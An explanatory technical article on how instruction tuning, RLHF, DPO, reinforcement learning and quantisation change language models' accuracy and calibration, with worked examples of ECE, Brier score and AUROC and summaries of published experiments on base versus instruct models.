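# How fine-tuning, RLHF and quantisation change a language model's accuracy and calibration, and how to detect it

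## Accuracy, confidence and the ways a language model is modified

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. Developers first pretrain the model on a very large collection of text. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the model into something that answers questions. Whoever runs the finished model often compresses its numbers to save memory. Each of these steps changes the model's probabilities, and through them its accuracy and calibration. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly, and calibration is how closely its confidence matches how often it is right. A modification can improve accuracy while making calibration worse, or the reverse.

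### From base model to released model

A base model has only been pretrained, which means it has been trained to predict the next token. It continues text and does not, by default, answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook with revisions up to November 2026, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of France. A base model may continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because they extend the pattern. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how one base model was trained, with pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then 100 billion tokens of selected material, then a stage on long documents. The selected material deliberately includes instructions and written-out reasoning, so a recent model called "base" may already have been trained on the kind of text that post-training uses.

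Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), comes next. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it as training on pairs of prompts and responses with the same next-token objective as before. Each example is a request followed by a good answer. Developers also wrap each message in a fixed format, the chat template, whose markers separate the user's words from the model's. After this stage, a model asked for the capital of France replies that it is Paris and stops.

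Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a model towards answers that people prefer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the usual method with InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of its GPT-3 model. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for an initial round of instruction tuning and then ranked alternative answers from the model. The researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict those rankings. The language model then generated answers to about 31,000 prompts, and the researchers adjusted it to make answers with a high predicted preference more likely. Most versions of RLHF also add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. The contractors preferred the answers of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175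 billion. However, because RLHF rewards answers that raters approve of, it can reward wrong answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same kind of data as RLHF but no reward model. Each training example contains a prompt, an answer that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected, and training shifts probability from the rejected answer towards the chosen one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) showed that a classification-style loss is enough to do this without reinforcement learning. Developers use DPO in place of RLHF more often than after it, although some use both.

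Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards a model according to an automatic check of its answers instead of a judgement of preference. A program compares the model's final number in a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the model's code, and the result is the reward. Lambert describes a cycle in which the model produces several answers to each of many questions, training moves it towards the correct ones, and the process repeats with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. Most reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, get much of their skill from RLVR or from imitating a model trained with it.

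Quantisation usually comes last. A model consists mostly of numbers called weights, and developers commonly store each one in 16 bits. Quantisation rounds the weights to a smaller set of values that need fewer bits. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights shrinks from about 16 gigabytes to a little over 4. Quantisation can also apply to the activations, which are the intermediate results of a computation, and to the attention cache, which holds what the model has computed about the text so far. The label W4A16 means 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, W8A8 means 8 bits for both, and KV-FP8 means an 8-bit attention cache. Quantisation often involves no training, and the person who does it frequently has no connection with the original developer.

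The order of the stages is a convention. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. All of post-training took about 9 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for the largest model. In several 2026 recipes in Lambert's survey, the developer instead trains ten or so specialist models by instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, then trains a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. Comparing a base model with its released version measures the combined effect of all the stages, so it is hard to tell which stage caused a change. Only developers as open as the Olmo team publish the versions in between.

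### Accuracy and calibration are separate properties

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) defines a model as calibrated when a fraction *p* of the predictions it makes with confidence *p* are correct. A model that attaches 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though it gets three questions in ten wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time but also attaches 70% confidence to every answer is far more accurate but badly calibrated, because it is underconfident. A model is overconfident when its confidence is higher than its accuracy.

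Two models that are each right 90% of the time are not interchangeable if only one has confidence that tracks its correctness, because that model's confidence helps identify its errors. This requires more than calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every answer is calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify errors. Confidence also has to be lower on wrong answers than on right ones, which is a matter of ranking and needs its own measure.

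### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model can spread its probability over several answers for two reasons. It may lack the relevant knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), in which case more training data or a reference work would help. Or the question may have more than one good answer (aleatoric uncertainty), in which case no amount of knowledge would narrow it down.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compares two medical questions. The first asks which hormone a person with type 1 diabetes lacks, and the only answer is insulin. The second asks which medication a person should take for type 2 diabetes, and metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all plausible, though not equally likely. A model that divides its probability among several hormones lacks knowledge, but one that divides it among several drugs may be exactly right. Dividing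 probability among answers can also be right when a question is ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) cites a question about the most common rock in the Earth's crust, where granite is correct for the continents and mafic rock for the ocean floor.

The model's probabilities cannot reveal which kind of uncertainty is at work. Tomov and colleagues write $p^*$ for the true distribution of good answers and $p$ for the model's distribution, and split the total uncertainty in two:

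$$\underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(p^* \,\|\, p)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The first term, the entropy of the true distribution, is large when many answers are good. The second, the epistemic term, measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one. For any model distribution $p$ over $K$ possible answers, the true distribution might equal $p$, which makes the epistemic term zero. It is also possible that the only correct answer is the one to which $p$ gives the least probability. That probability is at most $1/K$, so the epistemic term is at least $\log K$. The model's output is the same in both cases, so no calculation on it can distinguish them.

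Standard calibration metrics do no better, because they use only the model's confidence and whether its answer was marked right or wrong. This matters for ordinary benchmarks too. Staliūnaitė and colleagues estimate that about 16% of the questions in TriviaQA, a popular set of trivia questions with supposedly unique answers, are ambiguous. If tuning makes a model settle on one of two defensible answers where it used to waver between them, its measured confidence will rise and its accuracy may go up or down, depending on which answer the answer key lists, even if its knowledge hasn't changed.

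### What counts as the model's confidence

Calibration requires a number for confidence, and there are several candidates.

The most direct is answer-token probability. In a multiple-choice test it is the probability of the letter A, B, C or D. For a longer answer of $T$ tokens, let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the answer. The probability of the whole answer is the product:

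$$P(\text{answer}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_T$$

If an answer has four tokens with probability 0.8 each, the product of those probabilities is only 0.41. Because the product shrinks as answers get longer, evaluators often take its $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, which brings the score back to 0.8.

To measure P(True), the evaluator shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and reads off the probability of the token "true". A simpler method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage or a phrase from a fixed list. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) uses seven phrases from "very low" to "very high" and assigns them evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, so "medium" counts as 0.5.

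An evaluator can estimate a model's confidence from the agreement among its sampled answers, without asking it to state how confident it is. The evaluator asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the model gives the same answer. Seven matching answers out of ten give a confidence of 0.7. Different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris" and "The capital is Paris", have to count as a match. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) gives the reasoning that "confident models should yield stable answers across repeated generations", but a model can repeat the same mistake in all ten answers.

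These signals measure different things, and a model can be well calibrated on one and poorly on another. Even a single signal can change with the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probability of the same answers after different prompts, keeping each answer's mark and the model's stated percentage fixed. They tested five models on four sets of questions. The average token probability was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which also asked for a confidence. In 8 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, changing the prompt reversed which was better calibrated, token probability or stated percentage. An evaluator who tests a base model with one prompt and its tuned version with another could easily mistake an effect of the prompt for an effect of the tuning.

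### Three measures and one worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of the answers with confidence 0.9, and 48 of those are right. It gives the other 40 with confidence 0.6, and 24 of those are right. Its accuracy is (48 + 24) / 100, or 72%, and its mean confidence is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100, or 78%. The model is overconfident by six percentage points overall.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the $N$ answers into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

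$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$. The upper group has accuracy 48/60 = 0.8 and confidence 0.9, so its gap is 0.1. The lower group has accuracy 24/40 = 0.6 and confidence 0.6, so its gap is 0. ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. The result depends on the bin edges, and small samples bias it.

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $c_i$ in answer $i$ and the outcome $z_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

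$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

The 48 right answers at 0.9 confidence contribute 0.01 each, and the 12 wrong ones contribute 0.81 each. The 24 right answers at 0.6 confidence contribute 0.16 each, and the 16 wrong ones contribute 0.36 each. The sum over all 100 answers is 19.8, so the Brier score is 0.198. A lower score is better, as with ECE.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence ($c^+$) than a randomly chosen wrong one ($c^-$), with ties counting as half:

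$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

The example has 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which makes 2,016 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 48 × 16 = 768 pairs, and 48 × 12 + 24 × 16 = 960 pairs are ties, which count as half. AUROC is therefore (768 + 480) / 2,016, or about 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some definitions, including the one in Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, leave out the term for ties. This makes little difference when ties are very rare, but here it would give 0.38, as if the model were more confident when wrong. Ties are common with stated percentages because these tend to be round numbers.

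A reliability diagram plots the same data, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A perfectly calibrated model lies on the diagonal, and points below it mean overconfidence. This model has one point on the diagonal, at confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0.6, and another 0.1 below it, at confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.8. The diagram shows that all of the error comes from the confident answers, which can't be seen from the single figure of 0.06. Printing the number of answers beside each point is useful because a point based on only five answers can lie far from the diagonal by chance.

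Small changes to the example pull the measures apart:

| Case | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72% | 0.06 | 0.198 | 0.62 |
| The 0.9 group lowered to 0.8 | 72% | 0 | 0.192 | 0.62 |
| Every answer at 0.72 | 72% | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| Four more right, every answer at 0.95 | 76% | 0.19 | 0.219 | 0.50 |

Lowering the overconfident group's confidence to 0.8 removes the calibration error and doesn't change AUROC, because the order of the answers stays the same. Giving every answer a confidence of 0.72 also brings ECE to zero, but the confidences then no longer help identify which answers are likely to be wrong. The Brier score gets worse in that case, which is a good reason to report it alongside ECE.

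However, both ECE and the Brier score depend on accuracy. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) consider a model that gives every answer the same confidence $q$ and has accuracy $a$. Its ECE is $|a - q|$ and its Brier score is $q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$. With $q$ at 0.9, a rise in accuracy from 72% to 80% cuts ECE from 0.18 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.234 to 0.170, although the model's confidence has not changed. A lower ECE after tuning may therefore mean only that the model gets more questions right.

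Published figures also differ in which answers they include. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compute ECE and the Brier score over all four options of a multiple-choice question, so 100 questions supply 400 pairs of confidence and outcome, three quarters of them for wrong options. The worked example includes only the answer the model gave. ECE values computed in these two ways are not comparable.

The model in the last row of the table would rank four points higher on an accuracy leaderboard, but it would give users every answer at 95% confidence and mislead them about a quarter of the time. Developers' own reports rarely cover calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the reports for nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. Anyone who tunes or quantises a model therefore has to measure calibration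 themselves, against a baseline that includes the unmodified model, the serving software and the prompt.

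## Why a pretrained model's probabilities start out calibrated

A base model is a useful baseline for calibration because pretraining already pushes its probabilities towards the observed frequencies. This follows from the loss, the number that training reduces, even though developers don't aim for it. The effect extends from single tokens to whole answers, but not when the model writes out its reasoning first.

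### How the loss penalises miscalibration

At each position in a pretraining text, the model's loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that on a large set of questions a model gives 70% to its first-choice answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. If the model gave its first choice probability $q$ instead, and kept the other answers in their old proportions, the part of the average loss that depends on $q$ would be

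$$L(q) = -0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q)$$

This loss is 0.696 at $q = 0.7$ and reaches its minimum, 0.673, at $q = 0.6$. The model could therefore reduce its loss by 0.023 per question by lowering its confidence across the whole set, without learning anything about any individual question. A long training run should already have made such a simple improvement.

Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) turned this intuition into a theorem in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* A proper loss, such as log loss, has its lowest average when the stated probabilities match the true ones. They proved that a predictor trained on such a loss is calibrated if, and only if, no simple adjustment of its outputs would noticeably reduce the loss. This condition applies to the loss on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide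 to their loss on new images, and some of them were severely overconfident. Language models train on so much text that their loss on new text is nearly the same as their training loss.

In a multiple-choice test the whole answer is one token, so if the model's next-token probabilities are calibrated, so are its probabilities for the answers. The usual evidence for this is Kadavath et al. (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023). Open-ended questions are harder, because the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer.

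### From wordings to meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, deal with wording by means of a collapsing function, $B$, which assigns every possible response $z$ to a question $x$ to a class of responses with the same meaning. The probability of class $k$ is the sum over all its wordings:

$$\pi_x(k) = \sum_{z \,:\, B(x,z) = k} p(z \mid x)$$

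Semantic confidence is the probability of the most likely class. Semantic accuracy is 1 if that class contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A model is semantically calibrated if it is calibrated on these two quantities.

There are too many possible wordings to add up all their probabilities, so the researchers estimate the sum by sampling. Their example is a question about the capital of France. Suppose, with invented counts, that 50 samples contain "Paris" 19 times, "It's Paris" 10 times and "The capital of France is Paris" 6 times, along with 10 answers that mean Rome and 5 that mean Berlin. The first 35 mean the same thing and are grouped into one class, so semantic confidence is 35/50, or 0.70, although the most common single wording has a frequency of 0.38. The Paris class is correct, so this question counts as a success at confidence 0.70.

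The estimate is noisy, with a standard error of about 0.065 for 50 samples and a true probability of 0.7. Semantic accuracy differs from ordinary accuracy because it scores the most common answer among the samples rather than a single response.

### What is proved and what is conjectured

Nakkiran and colleagues argue in three steps that the loss argument also applies to classes of meaning. This isn't obvious, because pretraining doesn't explicitly use those classes.

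They fully prove the first step, which is an equivalence between calibration and what they call local loss optimality. Consider adjustments that look only at the semantic confidence $c$ and then raise or lower every response in the top class by the same factor:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto \begin{cases} p(z \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} & \text{if } z \text{ is in the top class} \\ p(z \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

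Here $\tau$ is any function of confidence with values between −1 and 1. Lowering confidence from 70% to 60% means multiplying the probability of every Paris-type response by $e^{\tau} \approx 0.64$ and then rescaling. Let $a(c)$ be the share of questions at confidence $c$ that the model gets right. As $\tau$ increases from zero, the average loss on those questions initially changes at the rate $c - a(c)$. If the model is overconfident, this rate is positive, so a negative $\tau$ reduces the loss. If the model is calibrated, the rate is zero, and because the loss is convex in $\tau$, no adjustment of any size reduces it. So a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind lowers its loss. The theorem holds for any collapsing function.

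The second step is to assume that pretraining leaves a base model with no easily learned change that would reduce its loss. Existing theory supports a weaker version of this assumption. The stronger version seems plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible one.

In the third step, Nakkiran and colleagues ask when these adjustments are easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time, so to make Paris-type answers less likely it has to change the probability of the first token before the answer exists. They prove that the adjusted probability of token $z_i$ has a simple form:

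$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\bigl[1 + (e^{\tau(c)} - 1)\, g_i\bigr]$$

where $g_i$ is the chance that the response will end up in the top class once it contains $z_i$. With the factor of 0.64, a first token "Paris" has $g_i$ near 1, and its weight falls to about 0.64 of what it was. "Rome" has $g_i$ near 0 and keeps its weight. "The" could still lead to any city, so if its $g_i$ is 0.7 its weight falls to about 0.75. A small circuit can do this arithmetic if the model can already compute $g_i$. The proof shows that the adjustment is easy to represent, not that training would find it.

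A base model should be semantically calibrated if it can predict, from the question alone, the distribution of answers it will give. An evaluator can test this condition without an answer key, because the model doesn't have to predict which answer is correct.

### The experiments

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on base and instruct (post-trained) models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used four sets of open questions: GSM8K (school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level mathematics), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (difficult factual questions). Each prompt contained five example questions with answers, which set the style of the response: a word or phrase ("concise"), a full sentence, or, for mathematics only, a chain of reasoning before the answer. They took up to 10,000 questions from each set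 and sampled 50 responses per question. They grouped short mathematical answers by string matching and used another language model, Qwen3-14B, to group most of the rest. They measured calibration error with SmoothECE, which replaces the bins of ECE with a smooth average, and set it up to give values comparable to ECE with bins 0.05 wide.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, in either style. The error did not depend on how accurate the model was, and models with under a billion parameters did about as well as large ones. Many instruct models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The SmoothECE values for three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 show the size of the differences:

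| Model | Base, concise | Base, sentence | Base, reasoning | Instruct, concise | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.941 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.951 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The instruct models' calibration errors for concise answers are suspiciously high. An overconfident model can only have an error of 0.95 if its samples almost always agree and are almost always wrong. This may be partly because the model handles the required answer format badly, so these figures are weak evidence about post-training in general. The errors for sentence answers are more credible, at about 0.5 for the instruct models and 0.03 or less for the base models.

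These comparisons combine all the stages of post-training. To separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and DPO, the researchers compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B-v0.1, a Zephyr model made from it by supervised fine-tuning, and another Zephyr model trained with both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, because supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss, whereas DPO replaces it with a loss on preferences, and the theory gives no reason to expect calibration from that loss. However, this is only one lineage, and Nakkiran and colleagues have since described the cause more broadly. Their 2025 abstract specified reinforcement learning, but the abstract of the version published at ICLR 2026 attributes the damage to "instruction-tuning procedures" in general.

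A further experiment tested the condition that a model can predict its own answers. The researchers added a LoRA adapter (a small set of trainable weights) to five Qwen2.5 base models and trained it to produce the original model's final answers directly from GSM8K questions. They tested three response styles per model, giving 15 cases. Calibration error was low where the adapter closely matched the model's answer distribution. The match was poor and the error high when models wrote out chains of reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences. This is a correlation within one model family and one question set, but it is the most direct evidence for the proposed mechanism.

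### Where the calibration stops

Reasoning breaks the condition because the model can't predict its final answer until it has worked through the problem. In the table, base models' calibration error rises from about 0.02 to 0.2 or more when they reason, because they become underconfident. Suppose 28 of 50 chains of reasoning reach the correct number and the other 22 scatter over various mistakes. Semantic confidence is then 0.56, which accurately describes how often a single chain succeeds. It is far too low as a confidence in the most common answer, because on GSM8K that answer is correct almost every time.

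A model's calibration can worsen as it generates longer text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's entropy, the average of $-\ln p$ per token on text it generates, with its log loss, the same average on human text. The two should be equal. In base models with up to 72 billion parameters, entropy started near the log loss but rose as the text got longer. Pretraining always supplies a human-written context, whereas a generating model has to continue from its own output, where one odd token can derail what follows. By the paper's fitted exponents, making a model ten times larger reduces the gap by only about 11% on prose, but by about half on code. The gap measures uncertainty about text rather than about whether answers are right, but it gives reason to doubt that good next-token calibration will survive a long chain of reasoning.

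Calibration also depends on the questions. The theory strictly applies only to the model's training distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues extend it to benchmarks by assuming that pretraining data are broad enough to include similar questions. They expect exceptions such as TruthfulQA, whose questions are built around common misconceptions, because human text favours wrong answers to them. A model can also be calibrated over a whole benchmark but overconfident on one topic and underconfident on another.

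The prompt matters for the same reason. In *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (2023), the Mistral-7B base model's ECE in one test fell from 0.193 with no examples in the prompt to 0.059 with one and 0.043 with eight, but in another test it rose from 0.054 with none to 0.121 with one. An evaluator who gives a base model a question without examples may record a calibration error that comes mostly from the unfamiliar format. None of these results covers percentages that the model states in words, which Nakkiran and colleagues left out of their study.

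### The baseline for a reasoning model

A reasoning model differs from its base model in its training and usually also in how it answers, so the base model's response style can determine which of the two looks better calibrated. For Qwen3-8B on OpenMathInstruct-2, the calibration error is 0.017 when the base model answers concisely and 0.126 when the instruct model reasons, so post-training seems to have made calibration about seven times worse. But when the base model also reasons, its error is 0.203, and post-training seems to have improved calibration. The 4B and 14B models show the same reversal.

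Comparing base and instruct models when both reason isolates the effect of post-training, but the base model is then no longer well calibrated. On this question set, base models that reason are generally underconfident and instruct models that reason are generally overconfident, so a smaller calibration error after post-training can hide a change from underconfidence to overconfidence. Reporting mean confidence minus accuracy, with its sign, would reveal that change.

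The evaluator must also measure confidence at the same point in both responses. *CALIBER* (2026) treats confidence before and after reasoning as two different quantities, because the model has much more information by the end.

Some calibration methods also use the base model to estimate confidence in the post-trained model's answers, by reading off the probability the base model assigns to each answer. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tried this with five Qwen3 reasoning models and their base versions on five datasets, both with and without the chain of reasoning. For every model and dataset, the base model's probabilities did worse than agreement among the reasoning model's own samples, probably because long chains of reasoning are too unlike the text on which the base model is calibrated. The confidence for a reasoning model's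 answers should therefore come from the reasoning model itself, even when the base model is the baseline.

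## What instruction tuning changes

Released chat models tend to be overconfident where their base models were not. Instruction tuning is an obvious candidate cause, since it is usually the first stage after pretraining. But it uses the same log loss as pretraining, which favours calibration, so it is unclear why instruction tuning would make models overconfident.

### How the same loss can spoil calibration

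Instruction tuning applies the log loss to a reference answer for each prompt. As in pretraining, this favours calibration only if the loss on new questions stays close to the loss on the training examples. But instruction tuning often uses far fewer examples and makes several full passes, called epochs, through them.

Suppose a model gives 60% to its first-choice answer on some type of question and is right 60% of the time. In the first epoch, raising that confidence to 95% would increase the average loss from 0.67 to 1.23, because of the questions the model gets wrong. By the third epoch, the model may have memorised the reference answers. Its first choice on the training examples is then always the reference answer, and going from 60% to 95% cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.05. Training now rewards confidence in the reference answer whether or not the model had any knowledge to base it on.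 If the higher confidence carries over to new questions, the model becomes overconfident, because it is still right only 60% of the time on those.

Pretraining text contains few conversations with the chat template's markers, so there is little reason to expect a model's probabilities to be calibrated after them. Any calibration in that format comes mostly from post-training. Tuned models also often begin a reply with a word such as "Certainly", so on multiple-choice questions the probabilities of the letters A to D at the start of the reply are a poor guide to accuracy.

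### Tuning and template measured separately

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the two effects by testing six pairs of base and instruct models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They tested each base model with a plain prompt, and each instruct model once with the same plain prompt and once with its chat template. When they used the chat template, they began the model's reply with "Answer:" so that a letter would come next. They used the letter's probability as the model's confidence.

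| Model | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: instruct | Accuracy: with template | ECE: base | ECE: instruct | ECE: with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 68.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 78.6% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 69.8% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 82.1% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
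| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 57.0% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| Average | 68.1% | 71.8% | 72.9% | 0.062 | 0.193 | 0.220 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. The Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.217 with tuning and to 0.232 with the template, so the gain in accuracy did not make up for the loss of calibration. The increase in ECE ranged from 0.02 for the larger Llama model to 0.32 for the smaller Gemma model.

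The sample seems to be small. Fifteen of the 18 accuracy figures are exact multiples of 1/285, which suggests 285 questions, or five per subject. The template's average gain in accuracy would then be about three questions per model. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model could easily show an ECE of 0.04. Tuning changes ECE by well over that for most of the models, but the template's effect on any single model may be noise.

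The paper describes ECE over all four options, but the figures in its table look more like ECE for the chosen answer alone. With the template, Gemma 3 4B is right 58% of the time and has a published ECE of 0.42. If it put all its probability on its choice every time, its ECE would be 0.42 for the chosen answers and only 0.21 over all four options.

The researchers then asked the models for their confidence directly. They presented each of the four options as the answer and measured confidence as P(True), a stated percentage and a phrase from "very low" to "very high". Tuning raised the calibration error in all 18 combinations of model and method. With P(True), the average ECE rose from 0.096 to 0.272. The template's effect was less consistent. It raised the P(True) average to 0.288 but lowered the error for three of the six models (Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen3 models).

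### Answers presented as the model's own

The template also matters because it marks who wrote each part of the conversation. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the model's turn or the user's, then asked the instruct models how likely it was to be correct. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 15.8 points with P(True), 18.1 with percentages and 26.8 with phrases. ECE was also higher, by 9.8, 17.9 and 26.1 points respectively. The confidence gap also appeared on GSM8K, on TruthfulQA and on MMLU questions without listed options, where it averaged between 7 and 20 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 also had gaps of 7.6, 11.2 and 22.2 points on MMLU.

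The researchers call this an ownership bias. They think a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have produced the opposite result. When asking a model for its confidence in an answer it gave, they recommend presenting the answer as if the user had written it. With P(True), this lowered the instruct models' average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190, about halfway to the base models' 0.096.

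However, the researchers supplied these answers instead of having the models write them. They inserted all four options, including ones a model would never have chosen, so on MMLU the experiment measures the effect of an answer's position in the conversation. The wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer".

The improvement in ECE also needs careful interpretation, because three quarters of the inserted options were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would reduce the error. The models' average confidences in the four options should have added up to 100%, but they totalled between 198% and 315% when the answers were in the model's turn, and between 135% and 243% when they were in the user's. The plots show no clear separation between right and wrong answers. Moving the answers to the user's turn is easy and corrects some of the overconfidence, but there is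 little evidence that it helps to identify errors.

### How much of this is supervised tuning?

The instruct models in these comparisons had been through more than supervised tuning. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) notes that the released Qwen3 models had reinforcement learning as their last step, and the other families also went through preference training or reinforcement learning. The 13.1 points therefore measure the effect of all post-training. The same is true of the results in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026), which compared three other pairs and found higher confidence and worse calibration with little change in accuracy. Isolating the effect of supervised tuning requires tuning a base model and measuring it before any other training.

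In an early study, *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on equal-sized samples of Alpaca, which an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written tasks, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers had written. They measured calibration on ordinary text, facts from Wikipedia and MMLU. Alpaca harmed calibration more, and in almost every setting the harm grew with the number of epochs. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one epoch and became worse only later, which is consistent with the memorisation argument. They suspect that Alpaca did more damage because its examples are so alike. Training only a small LoRA adapter instead of all the weights nearly stopped the deterioration, and further epochs often changed ECE by only about 0.001.

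They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model for three epochs and found no significant further loss of calibration. This result is the source of the view that instruction tuning damages calibration and RLHF adds little further damage. The evidence is weaker than it looks because they ran the RLHF stage with LoRA, which had also limited the damage from instruction tuning. The preference data came from GPT-4's rankings rather than people's. The Zephyr models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested are evidence against this view, since their large calibration error appeared only after DPO.

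Newer measurements confirm that supervised tuning can do harm on its own. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, tuned three base models on two instruction datasets and tested them on GlobalMMLU, a version of MMLU in 42 languages. They also tried label smoothing, which changes the training target. Instead of asking for 100% on the reference token, it asks for about 90% and spreads the rest evenly over the alternatives. Even on a memorised example, the loss is then lowest at about 90%. The average ECE values were:

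| Base model | Before tuning | OpenHermes | OpenHermes, smoothed | Tulu 3 | Tulu 3, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.051 | 0.317 | 0.044 | 0.185 | 0.043 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.041 | 0.053 | 0.043 | 0.066 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.023 | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

Every model became less well calibrated, but only the smallest became much worse. Accuracy rose by one to five points. The problem is clearest in Yoruba, which is absent from the tuning data, because confidence rose while accuracy did not change. But on MMLU-ProX, a harder multilingual test, Mistral's ECE fell slightly, from 0.150 to about 0.13.

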